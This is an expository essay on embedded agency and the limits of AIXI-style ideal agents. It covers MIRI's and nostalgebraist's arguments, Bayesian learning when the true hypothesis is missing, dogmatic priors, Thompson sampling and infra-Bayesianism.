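Soares's second problem concerns action. In his Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long computation. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. So the agent's reward depends on the heat it gives off while thinking, as well as on its action. Hutter's framework can't represent this game, because its environments receive only the agent's actions. Soares wrote that if real agents faced only the problems this framework can represent, building a general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI.

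Soares gives an example of a problem that is absent in the ideal case but doesn't shrink as the approximations improve. It uses a version of Solomonoff's learner that considers only programs up to a certain length and runs each for a limited number of steps between observations. If the limits are 20 bits and a thousand steps, there are about two million programs, and the learner may need two billion steps to run them. A program that simulates a world containing the learner must take at least as many steps, which is far over the limit, so the learner assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit to two billion steps would admit worlds of that size, but the learner would then need about four quadrillion steps.

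The example applies to learners that run every hypothesis in full. Soares concludes that an embedded agent must be able to reason about environments it cannot compute, and that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed when he wrote.

Another of his examples shows that a problem can differ in kind from AIXI's without coming from embeddedness. Suppose an agent wants to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, and the true physics may not contain atoms in quite the sense the goal requires. AIXI avoids this difficulty because it receives its reward as a number. But an agent that wanted diamonds would still face it even if it stood outside the world and had unlimited computing power, because it would care about the world instead of its inputs.

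### The earlier debates

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012) tried to extend AIXI's mathematics to embedded agents. They proposed a formal measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. Demski and Garrabrant object that the measure takes the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who chooses an agent from outside the world, which an embedded agent cannot do. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

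In 2013 and 2014, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a series on the subject for the discussion site LessWrong. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), he debates an imaginary defender of AIXI called Xia. He argues that Solomonoff induction is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because it separates the reasoner from the world, not because it is uncomputable.

MIRI uses the term "naturalized induction" for learning about a world that includes oneself. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* objected that if naturalized induction is a computer program, AIXI already has it among its hypotheses. This is a strong point about prediction, since the loss bound covers every computable forecaster, including one that models itself as part of the world. But the agents that need naturalized induction are too small to run AIXI, and they can't search its hypotheses to find and use that program.

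In the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another essay in the series, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how many problems there were. Dai thought that much of naturalized induction might reduce to uncertainty about logical facts. Such facts can have consequences for physical objects. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no physical computer searching for counterexamples will ever find one. A decision is also a logical fact of this kind, about what some procedure outputs. An agent could choose by working out what would follow from each output its procedure might give. It might be unsure which objects carry out that procedure, but Dai considered this no different from being unsure whether a given computer is searching for counterexamples.

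Yudkowsky replied that this answered only part of the question. It left open which universes to consider and how likely each is, how to reason with a model smaller than the world it describes, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. Dai agreed that the first of these was unsolved, but thought that a good theory of logical uncertainty might also explain how to combine detailed and coarse models. Yudkowsky expected such a theory to resemble the bare rules of probability and to leave most of the work undone. If Dai was right, the many problems Demski and Garrabrant list may reduce to a few missing theories. They would still differ in kind from AIXI's problems, because AIXI has no logical uncertainty.

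### Partial hypotheses

An early reader of the 2018 essays objected that a hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world to be useful. An agent too small to state the full truth could still ask whether a smaller claim is true, and update on the evidence in the ordinary way. People seem to do this all the time, as when a weather forecaster predicts rain without a theory of the stock market.

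The best answer starts from Demski and Garrabrant's remark that Bayes' rule needs every hypothesis to assign a probability to what the agent observes. Suppose one hypothesis gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and no probability for anything else. A second hypothesis gives a 50% chance of rain and, independently, a 50% chance that the train will be late. The two start out equally likely. If it rains and the train is late, the second hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 25%. The first implies only that the probability was between 0 and 80%, so after the update the first hypothesis could have any probability from 0 to about 76%.

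The agent could ignore the train and update on the rain alone, which would give the first hypothesis a probability of about 62%. This is sensible if the hypotheses differ only about the weather, so the objection succeeds in those cases. But it doesn't help the agent compare a hypothesis that covers only rain with one that covers only trains. The agent could also read the first hypothesis as "the true world, whatever else it contains, has an 80% chance of rain". The probability of a late train would then be an average over all the complete worlds that fit this description, which the agent is too small to calculate.

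A similar exchange took place in the comments on *Embedded World-Models*. A reader asked why an agent couldn't predict itself with a rough model of its own behaviour, as people do when they rehearse a conversation. MIRI's side replied that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty.

A small agent may still be able to learn in a principled way. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop for agents whose environment may not be among their hypotheses. It borrows from imprecise probability, which allows an agent to hold a range of probabilities where a Bayesian would need a single number. This lets the agent work with partial hypotheses, but it requires a different account of belief, which could not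 have been reached by giving AIXI less memory and time.

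## The case that no ideal theory of this form can guide an embedded agent

The researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, like Demski and Garrabrant, hope to find a theory that would do for embedded agents what AIXI does for agents outside the world. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), argues that nobody can reasonably want such a theory. The post began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, two days after that essay appeared. He was already unenthusiastic about AIXI, but here he goes further and predicts that properly grappling with embeddedness will make theories of this general type irrelevant or useless.

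### Searching over everything feasible

Let $S$ be the set of strategies that some kind of agent can actually carry out. The agent's observations contain information about how well each strategy would do, so we can define a rule $R$ of finding the best strategy in $S$, given the observations, and following it. Most theories instead average over the strategies, giving more weight to those with a better record. An agent that could follow $R$ would do about as well as the best strategy in $S$, since it would have that strategy available.

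However, $R$ is usually not in $S$. In Solomonoff's theory, $S$ contains the computable predictors and $R$ is uncomputable. $R$ is also outside $S$ in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. There $S$ contains strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and $R$ takes longer. A computer can run logical induction, so nostalgebraist's complaint goes beyond AIXI being uncomputable.

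Putnam's argument against computable universal forecasters shows why a cleverer choice of $R$ wouldn't help. The argument applies to any set $S$ that contains, for each of its forecasters, another that runs the first and bets against it. The computable forecasters and the polynomial-time forecasters both form such a set, so no member of either set can keep up with all the others in it.

Theorists accept that $R$ lies outside $S$ because they are describing ideal behaviour. Nostalgebraist thinks they give up more than they realise. Any agent we can build is a single member of $S$, so every fact about good reasoning that can go into its design is already "hidden inside" one of the strategies. If it is a good idea to average over several models and penalise complicated ones, a program that does this is a Turing machine, and therefore already one of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture. The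 theory's own averaging happens one level up, over the programs themselves. On this view, a designer can learn from it only how much more one could gain by averaging uncomputably.

Chess-playing neural networks show that a single strategy can contain useful search. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan (2024) interviews Jenner about his work on how such networks look ahead internally. Someone who ranked all possible chess programs by their results would treat such a network as one entry and learn nothing about the look-ahead that made it good.

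### The chess player and the hydration theory

Nostalgebraist finds it misleading to say, as defenders of AIXI often do, that good practical methods approximate it. He imagines a rule for chess that polls every possible player and gives more weight to the moves of those with better records. A strong player's moves will resemble the ones this rule would select, even though the player consults nobody. Two students who each get 98 out of 100 questions right must agree on at least 96 answers, even if neither has seen the other's paper. Any strategy that does nearly as well as possible will likewise tend to behave like $R$, whatever the reason for its success.

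A commenter objected that this confuses behaviour with implementation. When people call neural networks universal function approximators, they mean that the outputs match, not the internal workings. Nostalgebraist replied that his argument depends on distinguishing the two. The rule may accurately describe a good player's moves, but it can't explain why one player is good and another bad.

Another commenter thought that the rule resembled existing methods such as neural architecture search, which tests a sample of network designs. Nostalgebraist answered with a deliberately ridiculous theory of rationality, under which one should do the most rational thing and also remember to stay hydrated. Most rational behaviour conforms to this theory. Its supporters could count another success whenever drinking water turns out to be wise, but all of the theory's success comes from its first half. He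 suspects that ideal theories are empty in a similar way, though less obviously.

If he is right, such theories should seem to explain existing methods, and new ones after the fact, without helping anyone invent them. He thinks machine learning fits this pattern. Many of its techniques can be read as Bayesian averaging over some family of models, but most of the excitement is about the families themselves, and neural networks did not come from Bayesian first principles. Practical lore also tends to come before theory, as Occam's razor came before Solomonoff's theory of induction.

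The record is more mixed than this suggests. The commenter who mentioned architecture search pointed out that modern computational Bayesian methods look like attempts to start from the impractical ideal and keep as much of it as possible. Shannon also started from an ideal, a search of chess that no machine could finish.

### When the rule has something to add

$R$ has feasible implications only if $S$ is small enough to leave out something an agent could do. This answer to the question in nostalgebraist's title is a larger concession than the rest of the post might suggest.

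One commenter's example, predicting a biased coin from its past flips, shows how this can happen. Let $S$ contain only forecasters that give heads the same fixed probability on every flip, with one forecaster for each number between 0 and 1. A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on all of them, and has seen $h$ heads in $n$ flips, gives the next flip a probability of heads of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

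After 70 heads in 100 flips, this is 71/102, or about 0.70. The Bayesian needs only two counters to average over infinitely many forecasters, so $R$ is practical advice in this case. The average is not in $S$, because its forecasts change as the flips come in. Over 100 flips, its total log loss is guaranteed to be less than 6.7 bits above that of the best fixed forecaster chosen with hindsight.

Nostalgebraist's argument therefore applies to reasoning over a set of models so large that it already contains every reasoner one could build, but not to ordinary Bayesian reasoning over a limited set. Solomonoff's hypothesis space is that large for prediction, but AIXI also plans, which it does by searching over actions.

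A commenter made a version of this point, insisting that AIXI searches a tree of possible futures rather than choosing from a set of strategies. A practical program can prune that tree. If it considers four moves at each step and looks five steps ahead, it has 1,024 sequences to examine. With 35 moves at each step, a fairly typical number of legal moves in chess, it would have more than 52 million. The commenter is right about planning. A program that searches through moves is not itself one of the moves, so the ideal of searching them all can guide someone writing a program that searches a few. But the same argument doesn't work for AIXI's account of prediction, where the hypotheses already include every computable forecaster.

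### Why a truncated ideal sometimes works

In the comments under MIRI's essay, one reader used chess as a counterexample. Minimax search finds the best move by working back from the end of the game, assuming that each player always chooses the move that is best for them. No computer can complete this search for chess, but a program that looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a simple rule, such as counting pieces, plays decently. The ideal therefore seems to have guided programmers even though nobody could carry it out. Beal, in a thesis from the late 1990s, described minimax search as essential to almost all programs that played games at the level of human experts.

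Nostalgebraist replied that one can often describe the same optimum in several ways, and that each description leads to a different series of approximations. How good a series is after a given number of terms depends on the series, since they all reach the same optimum in the end. He illustrated this with series for $\pi$, and two famous ones make the contrast plain. The first is Leibniz's:

$$\pi = 4-\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{5}-\frac{4}{7}+\cdots$$

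The second comes from a formula of John Machin's, in which each arctangent has a series of its own:

$$\pi = 16\arctan\frac{1}{5}-4\arctan\frac{1}{239},\qquad \arctan x = x-\frac{x^3}{3}+\frac{x^5}{5}-\cdots$$

Ten terms of Leibniz's series give 3.04 for $\pi$, while three terms of each arctangent in Machin's formula give 3.1416, which is correct to four decimal places. The gap widens at higher accuracy. John D. Cook recounts that Isaac Asimov asked in 1977 how many terms of Leibniz's series it would take to approximate $\pi$ more closely than 355/113 does, and that Richard Johnsonbaugh later found that it takes 3,748,630. Five terms of each arctangent in Machin's formula are enough. Both calculations truncate an exact expression for $\pi$, so having an exact expression to truncate can't explain why one is so much better than the other.

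Perfect chess can also be described in several ways, including as a complete minimax search and as a table listing the best move in every position. A table cut down to a million entries would run out early in most games.

Even a truncated minimax search is not guaranteed to help. Suppose a scoring rule misjudges whether a position is won or lost one time in ten, independently for each position. You are in a lost position with ten legal moves, all of which lead to lost positions. If you apply the rule directly, you have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that you are winning. If you look one move ahead, you will think so whenever the rule misjudges any of the ten resulting positions, which has a probability of $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Looking ahead works in real chess partly because errors in neighbouring positions are not independent, and because counting pieces is more reliable once a series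 of captures has finished, but neither fact follows from the definition of perfect play.

An account of perfect play also leaves out things that limited players need to know. If two moves both lead to a draw against a perfect opponent, minimax rates them equally, even if one sets a trap that most people would fall into. A losing player often does well to complicate the game in the hope of a mistake, but minimax gives no reason to do so, because it assumes an opponent who never makes one.

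So nostalgebraist is right that the ideal doesn't explain why depth-limited search succeeds, but his reply understates how much the ideal helped programmers. They could truncate the full search only after somebody had described it, and the description gave them a family of programs to try. Someone who starts from AIXI can similarly try a smaller hypothesis space and a shorter planning horizon, but must find out by other means whether the result is any good.

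The reader who raised minimax also suspected that the more general a problem is, the more its solution must resemble brute-force search. If so, the best practical approach may be a limited search over simple strategies, using a great deal of computing power. Nostalgebraist said this might be true, but that he objected to the idea of optimising over every procedure one could follow, including every procedure for optimising. A limited search avoids this objection because it can be run without being one of the strategies it searches.

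### Finding the assumption that failed

Another commenter compared nostalgebraist's position to saying that we don't need fluid dynamics, only airplanes. The commenter's main example came from computer vision, where working out how a depth camera has moved through a scene is very hard using the ideal formulation directly. A method that assumes two successive clouds of measured points differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation needs much less computation. When the system later misbehaves, the engineer can check the assumptions that made the problem manageable, such as the assumption that nothing in the scene was moving on its own.

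This is a good account of how engineers use ideals, but the camera problem differs from AIXI in a way that matters here. Its search space contains possible camera movements, and the practical method is not one of them. Nostalgebraist had already agreed that fully general theories can be valuable, and denied only that theories built on the pattern of $S$ and $R$ can explain why a particular practical method does well or badly.

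Even within that pattern, his claim that one can learn from $R$ only what doesn't fit into a practical strategy seems too strong, because the way an ideal agent fails can help us design a feasible one. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI never tests its belief that it will lose all future reward if it departs from a certain policy, even though it considers every computable hypothesis and has unlimited computing power. An engineer whose learning program gets stuck in the same way therefore knows that more computing power alone won't reliably fix the problem, and that the prior or the method of exploring may be at fault.

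### A mixture inside its own class

Some critics accepted the $S$ and $R$ schema but denied that $R$ always falls outside $S$. One gave Solomonoff's universal prior as a counterexample. The prior is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, a class that includes more than the computable predictors. It belongs to this class itself because a program can approximate its values from below, with estimates that never decrease.

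This is correct, and Putnam's argument does not apply to it, because building the rival forecaster requires knowing which symbol has a probability of at most 1/2. Estimates that can only rise never establish this, since they might always rise further.

The same commenter questioned how much the result shows. Some members of the class predict as well as the universal prior, up to a constant, without being mixtures of all programs, and perhaps the universal prior succeeds only by imitating one of them. Someone else replied with a simple example, a predictor that gives each possible first symbol a probability of exactly 1/2 and follows the mixture from then on. A true mixture can't do this, because some programs never print anything and their weight is lost, but the altered version predicts just as well. The replier compared it to a Swiss army knife with an added fishing hook, whose existence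 should surprise nobody. The first commenter agreed that the theorem didn't reveal a truly different rival, but thought it left open whether one exists.

For embedded agents, this $S$ includes strategies that an agent cannot carry out. The commenter acknowledged that the theory still fails as an account of embedded agency, because it is only guaranteed to predict computable environments well, and a computable environment would not contain an agent that used the universal prior.

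### Agents as powerful as their world

In the most effective reply, a commenter pointed out that AIXI-like agents can be embedded in uncomputable worlds. The commenter argued that nostalgebraist had therefore shown only that AIXI is a poor model of agents with limited resources, whether or not they are embedded.

Nostalgebraist at first expected the same pattern to recur one level up. In a world whose parts can do uncomputable things, the feasible strategies include uncomputable ones. AIXI considers only computable environments, so it is no longer optimal there, and the ideal becomes some more powerful rule. He could imagine this regress stopping at some level, but thought that level would matter little to the world he seems to live in.

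The commenter then pointed him to work on reflective oracles and said that embedded AIXIs converge on a Nash equilibrium against each other, meaning that none could do better by changing only its own policy. That claim overstated the result. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, Jan Leike's work showed that agents with the Bayes-optimal policy, the kind AIXI follows, generally do not converge to an equilibrium, but agents that use Thompson sampling do. An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it explores more than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

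What mattered to nostalgebraist was that the regress can stop, and later work has strengthened the case that it can. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) describes a class of limit-computable strategies that has a grain of truth in every computable game. In a repeated game, Bayesian players who know the rules converge to an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. Players who don't know the rules also converge to one if they use Thompson sampling. The class is far beyond what any computer can run, but its members can learn about one another without using anything stronger than the class itself.

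Nostalgebraist conceded the point, writing that he had filed the papers on reflective oracles under game theory when they were "really very relevant" to his concern. He also thought they created a difficulty for MIRI, because *Embedded World-Models* describes embedded agents as non-Bayesian and in need of resource-limited updates. Reflective AIXI has unlimited resources and updates by Bayes' rule, yet it is in a real sense embedded, since its world can contain agents like itself. He asked for clarification on whether the essay was meant to exclude it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) treats embeddedness separately from limits on computing power.

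Nostalgebraist then distinguished two things people might mean by a theory of rationality for embedded agents. It could be a theory with consequences for agents as powerful as the theory itself, or one with consequences for agents of arbitrarily low power. Reflective AIXI is the first kind. It explains why an agent that follows it is optimally designed, but not why a real robot might or might not be.

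His original argument still applies to the robot, which has far less computing power than any ideal agent discussed so far. To guide the robot's design, a theory would have to be limited in the same ways as the robot, which he thinks would make it "a very different sort of thing" from AIXI. One candidate is bounded optimality, which ranks programs by how well they perform on a given machine. By definition, the best program for the machine is then in $S$, although the search for it may not be.

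## When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A small robot can consider only a few of the ways the world might be, so its hypothesis space will usually leave out the true one. The loss bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that the true world is in that space. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that if a Bayesian agent gives the true environment any positive probability and keeps to one policy, its predictions eventually match what happens. An agent that gives the true environment no probability lacks this guarantee and may never settle on any hypothesis.

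### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches tosses of a fair coin and has only two hypotheses, that heads has a 40% chance and that it has a 60% chance. It starts out with equal confidence in both. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(60\%)}{P(40\%)}=(h-t)\,\ln 1.5$$

Each head adds $\ln 1.5$, about 0.405, to the log odds, and each tail subtracts the same amount. Since the coin is fair, the log odds follow a random walk without drift. Their typical distance from zero grows, but they are certain to keep returning to it.

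A lead of eight heads makes the agent 96% sure of the 60% hypothesis. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for either heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1. By then, there is about a 94% chance that the agent is more than 95% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. At some later point the lead will disappear and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and these swings will continue no matter how much data it receives.

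The agent still predicts nearly as well as the better of its two hypotheses. Suppose 5,050 of the 10,000 tosses were heads. The 60% hypothesis then loses about 10,265 bits, the 40% hypothesis loses almost 59 more, and the agent loses at most one bit more than the 60% hypothesis. But a forecaster who gave heads a 50% chance every time would have lost only 10,000 bits. The bound limits the agent's loss only relative to its own hypotheses, and here both of them lose about 0.03 bits per toss more than that forecaster.

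The agent is also not calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it considers 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. On nearly every toss, this agent gives heads a probability close to 40% or 60%, but heads comes up half the time. Its forecast is correct, at 50%, only when it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, which happens on a smaller and smaller share of tosses.

Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would solve this agent's problem, but having many hypotheses doesn't always help. Gelb considers the Bayesian from the earlier biased-coin example, who gives equal weight to every possible bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its forecast settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best any of its hypotheses can do. If the sequence instead runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3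 forever. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, even though the next run will be of the other side and twice as long.

### Means, hidden variables and causes

MIRI's essay lists three more things that can go wrong, and all of them are compatible with excellent predictions.

An agent's estimate of an average can be arbitrarily bad even when its excess log loss is small. Suppose a machine pays $1 on most days and $10 million on one day in a million, for an average of about $11 a day. An agent whose best hypothesis puts the jackpot at one day in a billion will expect an average of about $1.01. Its excess log loss is less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit per day, because log loss does not depend on the size of the payout.

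Estimates of hidden variables can fail too. If a medical program's hypotheses include only two infections, it may assign a probability near 1 to one of them when the patient has neither.

Finally, the agent may get causes wrong. If it has noticed that umbrellas and wet streets go together but has no hypothesis that includes rain, it can believe that umbrellas make streets wet or that wet streets bring out umbrellas. Either belief predicts what it sees as well as the truth does. The agent would discover its mistake only by acting on the belief, for example by handing out umbrellas on a dry day to wash the streets.

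### Why the bound doesn't protect an agent that acts

Bad beliefs do more harm once an agent acts on them. Suppose the agent with the fair coin can bet a dollar at even money on each toss, for a fee of ten cents. When it is confident that heads has a 60% chance, it expects to make 20 cents per bet before the fee and ten cents after it. In fact it loses ten cents per bet on average. It will bet whenever the counts of heads and tails differ by three or more, so over 10,000 tosses its expected loss is more than $900. Declining every bet would have cost nothing, but under each of its hypotheses, one side of the bet is profitable.

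The guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over to action because a predictor can check how every one of its hypotheses would have done on each symbol, while an agent sees only the result of the action it took. A predictor with a million equally trusted hypotheses falls at most 20 bits behind the best of them. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that when an agent assumes nothing about how its actions produce rewards, its regret, the reward it misses compared with the best strategy in a given set, grows with the square root of the number of strategies. A million strategies therefore multiply the regret by a thousand, and with infinitely many there may be no guarantee.

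Theorems about AIXI's actions therefore assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, and even then they guarantee little. AIXI earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, but only because it is defined as the policy that does so. Different weights in the prior make a different policy optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum by the standard of another. Doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy by the standard of at least one universal machine.

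Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property doesn't depend on the weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has it. If another policy departs from a given policy at some point, some computable environment gives full reward forever to an agent that follows the given policy at that point, and no reward to an agent that departs from it.

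### The dogmatic prior

The same paper shows how a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever exploring. The construction starts with any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$.

Next comes a special environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent presses left, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. If the agent ever presses right, $\nu$ pays no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Because the policy is computable, $\nu$ is a legitimate member of AIXI's hypothesis space. The dogmatic prior mixes the two, with a small number $\varepsilon$ as the weight of everything other than hell:

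$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal prior, since every environment that had a positive weight in $\xi$ keeps one.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent starts out favoring $\nu$ over $\xi$ at odds of 100 to 1. While it presses left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so only pressing right could change the odds. If the best possible future is worth 1, pressing right is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most 1/101. The agent will therefore press left as long as it expects that to be worth more than 0.01, even if pressing right would in fact lead to the best possible future.

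The same prior would add less than eight bits to a pure predictor's total loss. But if AIXI is rewarded for guessing bits correctly, a dogmatic prior can commit it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

One can object that nobody would choose this prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machine behind it is unnatural, but they have no criterion for a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no such ranking exists. The result also has exceptions. Hell cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, and a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally in some environments where every mistake can be undone, provided that it looks further and further ahead. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extends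 the construction to hypothesis spaces that don't contain the mixture itself.

In all these cases the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. Realizability may be necessary for the known guarantees, but it isn't enough to make AIXI act well.

### What Thompson sampling adds

Randomising the agent's choices solves part of the problem. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws an environment and acts as if it were the true one for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. The agent will eventually draw and act on any environment that keeps some posterior probability, so fear alone won't stop it from testing a belief.

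They prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The theorem holds for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, even if the environments are random and only partly observable, but it doesn't bound how fast the gap shrinks. They also prove that the agent's average regret per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and doesn't extend its planning horizon too quickly.

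Even the first theorem guarantees less than it seems to. Once an agent has fallen into a trap, every action is equally bad and therefore counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee must explore every trap, because it might contain a high reward. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) shows that any such agent will eventually be incapacitated. He proposes an agent called Mentee, which gives up the guarantee and explores only as a human mentor would. It learns to outperform the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

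None of this helps when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The proof for Thompson sampling relies on the true environment keeping some posterior probability. In the fair coin example, the agent would draw either the 40% or the 60% hypothesis and bet as if it were true.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Both of the gambler's hypotheses assign an exact chance to heads. In infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a hypothesis can be less specific because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent finds each action's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then picks the action for which this figure is highest. If its hypothesis is that the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, a bet on either side has a worst-case expected loss of 30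 cents, including the fee, so the agent correctly declines to bet.

The idea of using sets is older. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates it with a well-known puzzle about two urns. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the mixture in the other is unknown. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. A Bayesian who treats the colours alike has no reason to prefer either urn, because red has a probability of 50% in both. An agent that assigns the unknown urn a range of probabilities has a reason to prefer the first.

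Sets also let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Diffractor and Kosoy's example is the hypothesis that every other bit is 0, with no claim about the remaining bits. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) imagine a household robot that has ordinary probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how the people in the house behave, since their behaviour may depend on the robot's earlier actions in ways it can't model.

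This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the agent has many hypotheses and learns which ones hold. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and one hypothesis puts the chance between 58% and 62%, the agent can learn to bet on heads. It plans for the worst case only where the hypotheses it has learned don't rule that case out.

Updating is harder with sets. In an example from the 2020 essay, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever the result, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Planning to say "heads" when the coin lands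 heads would guarantee only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent discards the possibility of tails, either answer could get 0 or 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember the reward it would have received in each environment if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesian beliefs therefore include this number as well as the probabilities.

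### What it guarantees and what it costs

Let $h^*$ be a true hypothesis, in the sense that nature always stays within the set $h^*(x)$ when the agent takes action $x$. The agent's target is the best reward that this hypothesis can guarantee:

$$V^*=\max_x\;\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

Kosoy's 2024 paper showed that, for a broad class of problems, an agent's total reward over $T$ rounds can come within about $\sqrt T$ of $TV^*$, up to a factor that depends on the problem. Leaving that factor aside, the shortfall over a million rounds averages about a thousandth of a unit per round. The result holds however nature chooses from the set, even if its choices depend on everything the agent has done. If several hypotheses are true, Appel and Kosoy's guarantee applies to the one that has the highest $V^*$.

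However, $V^*$ is a modest target. A hypothesis that specifies too little about the world guarantees too little reward, so an agent that reaches $V^*$ may still miss most of the reward available. The hypothesis space must also contain some true partial hypothesis. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, but useful partial truths about a complicated world may themselves be long and hard to find.

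The first working infra-Bayesian learner shows the price of caution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, gave agents two levers, one of which usually paid better. In risky worlds the better lever also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent refused to put a probability on the world being risky. Its median regret compares with that of a Bayesian agent as follows:

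| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The Bayesian suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs when its prior was badly wrong, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian because it was cautious. The Bayesian's hypotheses always included risky worlds, so the experiment tests protection against a bad prior more than protection against the true world being missing from the hypotheses. The program also handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems in which actions have no lasting effect on the situation.

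The other difficulty is computation. Appel and Kosoy extended the guarantees to a simple form of reinforcement learning but left open whether any fast algorithm achieves them. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak described the first fast learner, for problems in which the average outcome obeys unknown linear equations. It keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible and takes the action whose worst case within that region is best. When observed outcomes don't fit, it enlarges the region, which happens only a few times even over a long run. They first proved a bound of about $T^{2/3}$ on the shortfall, and the AI model GPT 6 Astra improved this to $\sqrt T$.

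They also proved that small changes to the problem, such as a different shape for the set of possible outcomes, make it NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in general. Kosoy has also developed another branch of the theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she discussed in her AXRP interview. As of late 2026, infra-Bayesianism has strong theorems about what an agent could learn, but fast algorithms for very few cases.

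### Degree or kind

When an agent predicts things that don't respond to it, the harm from lacking the true hypothesis shrinks as its hypotheses get closer to the truth. If the agent with the fair coin had hypotheses of 49% and 51%, it would still swing between them forever. But it would waste only about 0.0003 bits per toss, a hundredth of what it wasted before, and it would never expect to win enough to cover the ten-cent fee. Better approximations to AIXI's hypothesis space therefore steadily reduce the harm.

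That remedy fails when the rest of the world responds to the agent. In Gelb's example, a Bayesian called Bob faces two yes-or-no questions and correctly gives each answer a probability of 1/2. A powerful predictor called Omega picks one of the questions, and Bob may bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet, and picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which has a probability of 1/4, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average, even though the bet looks favourable given his probabilities.

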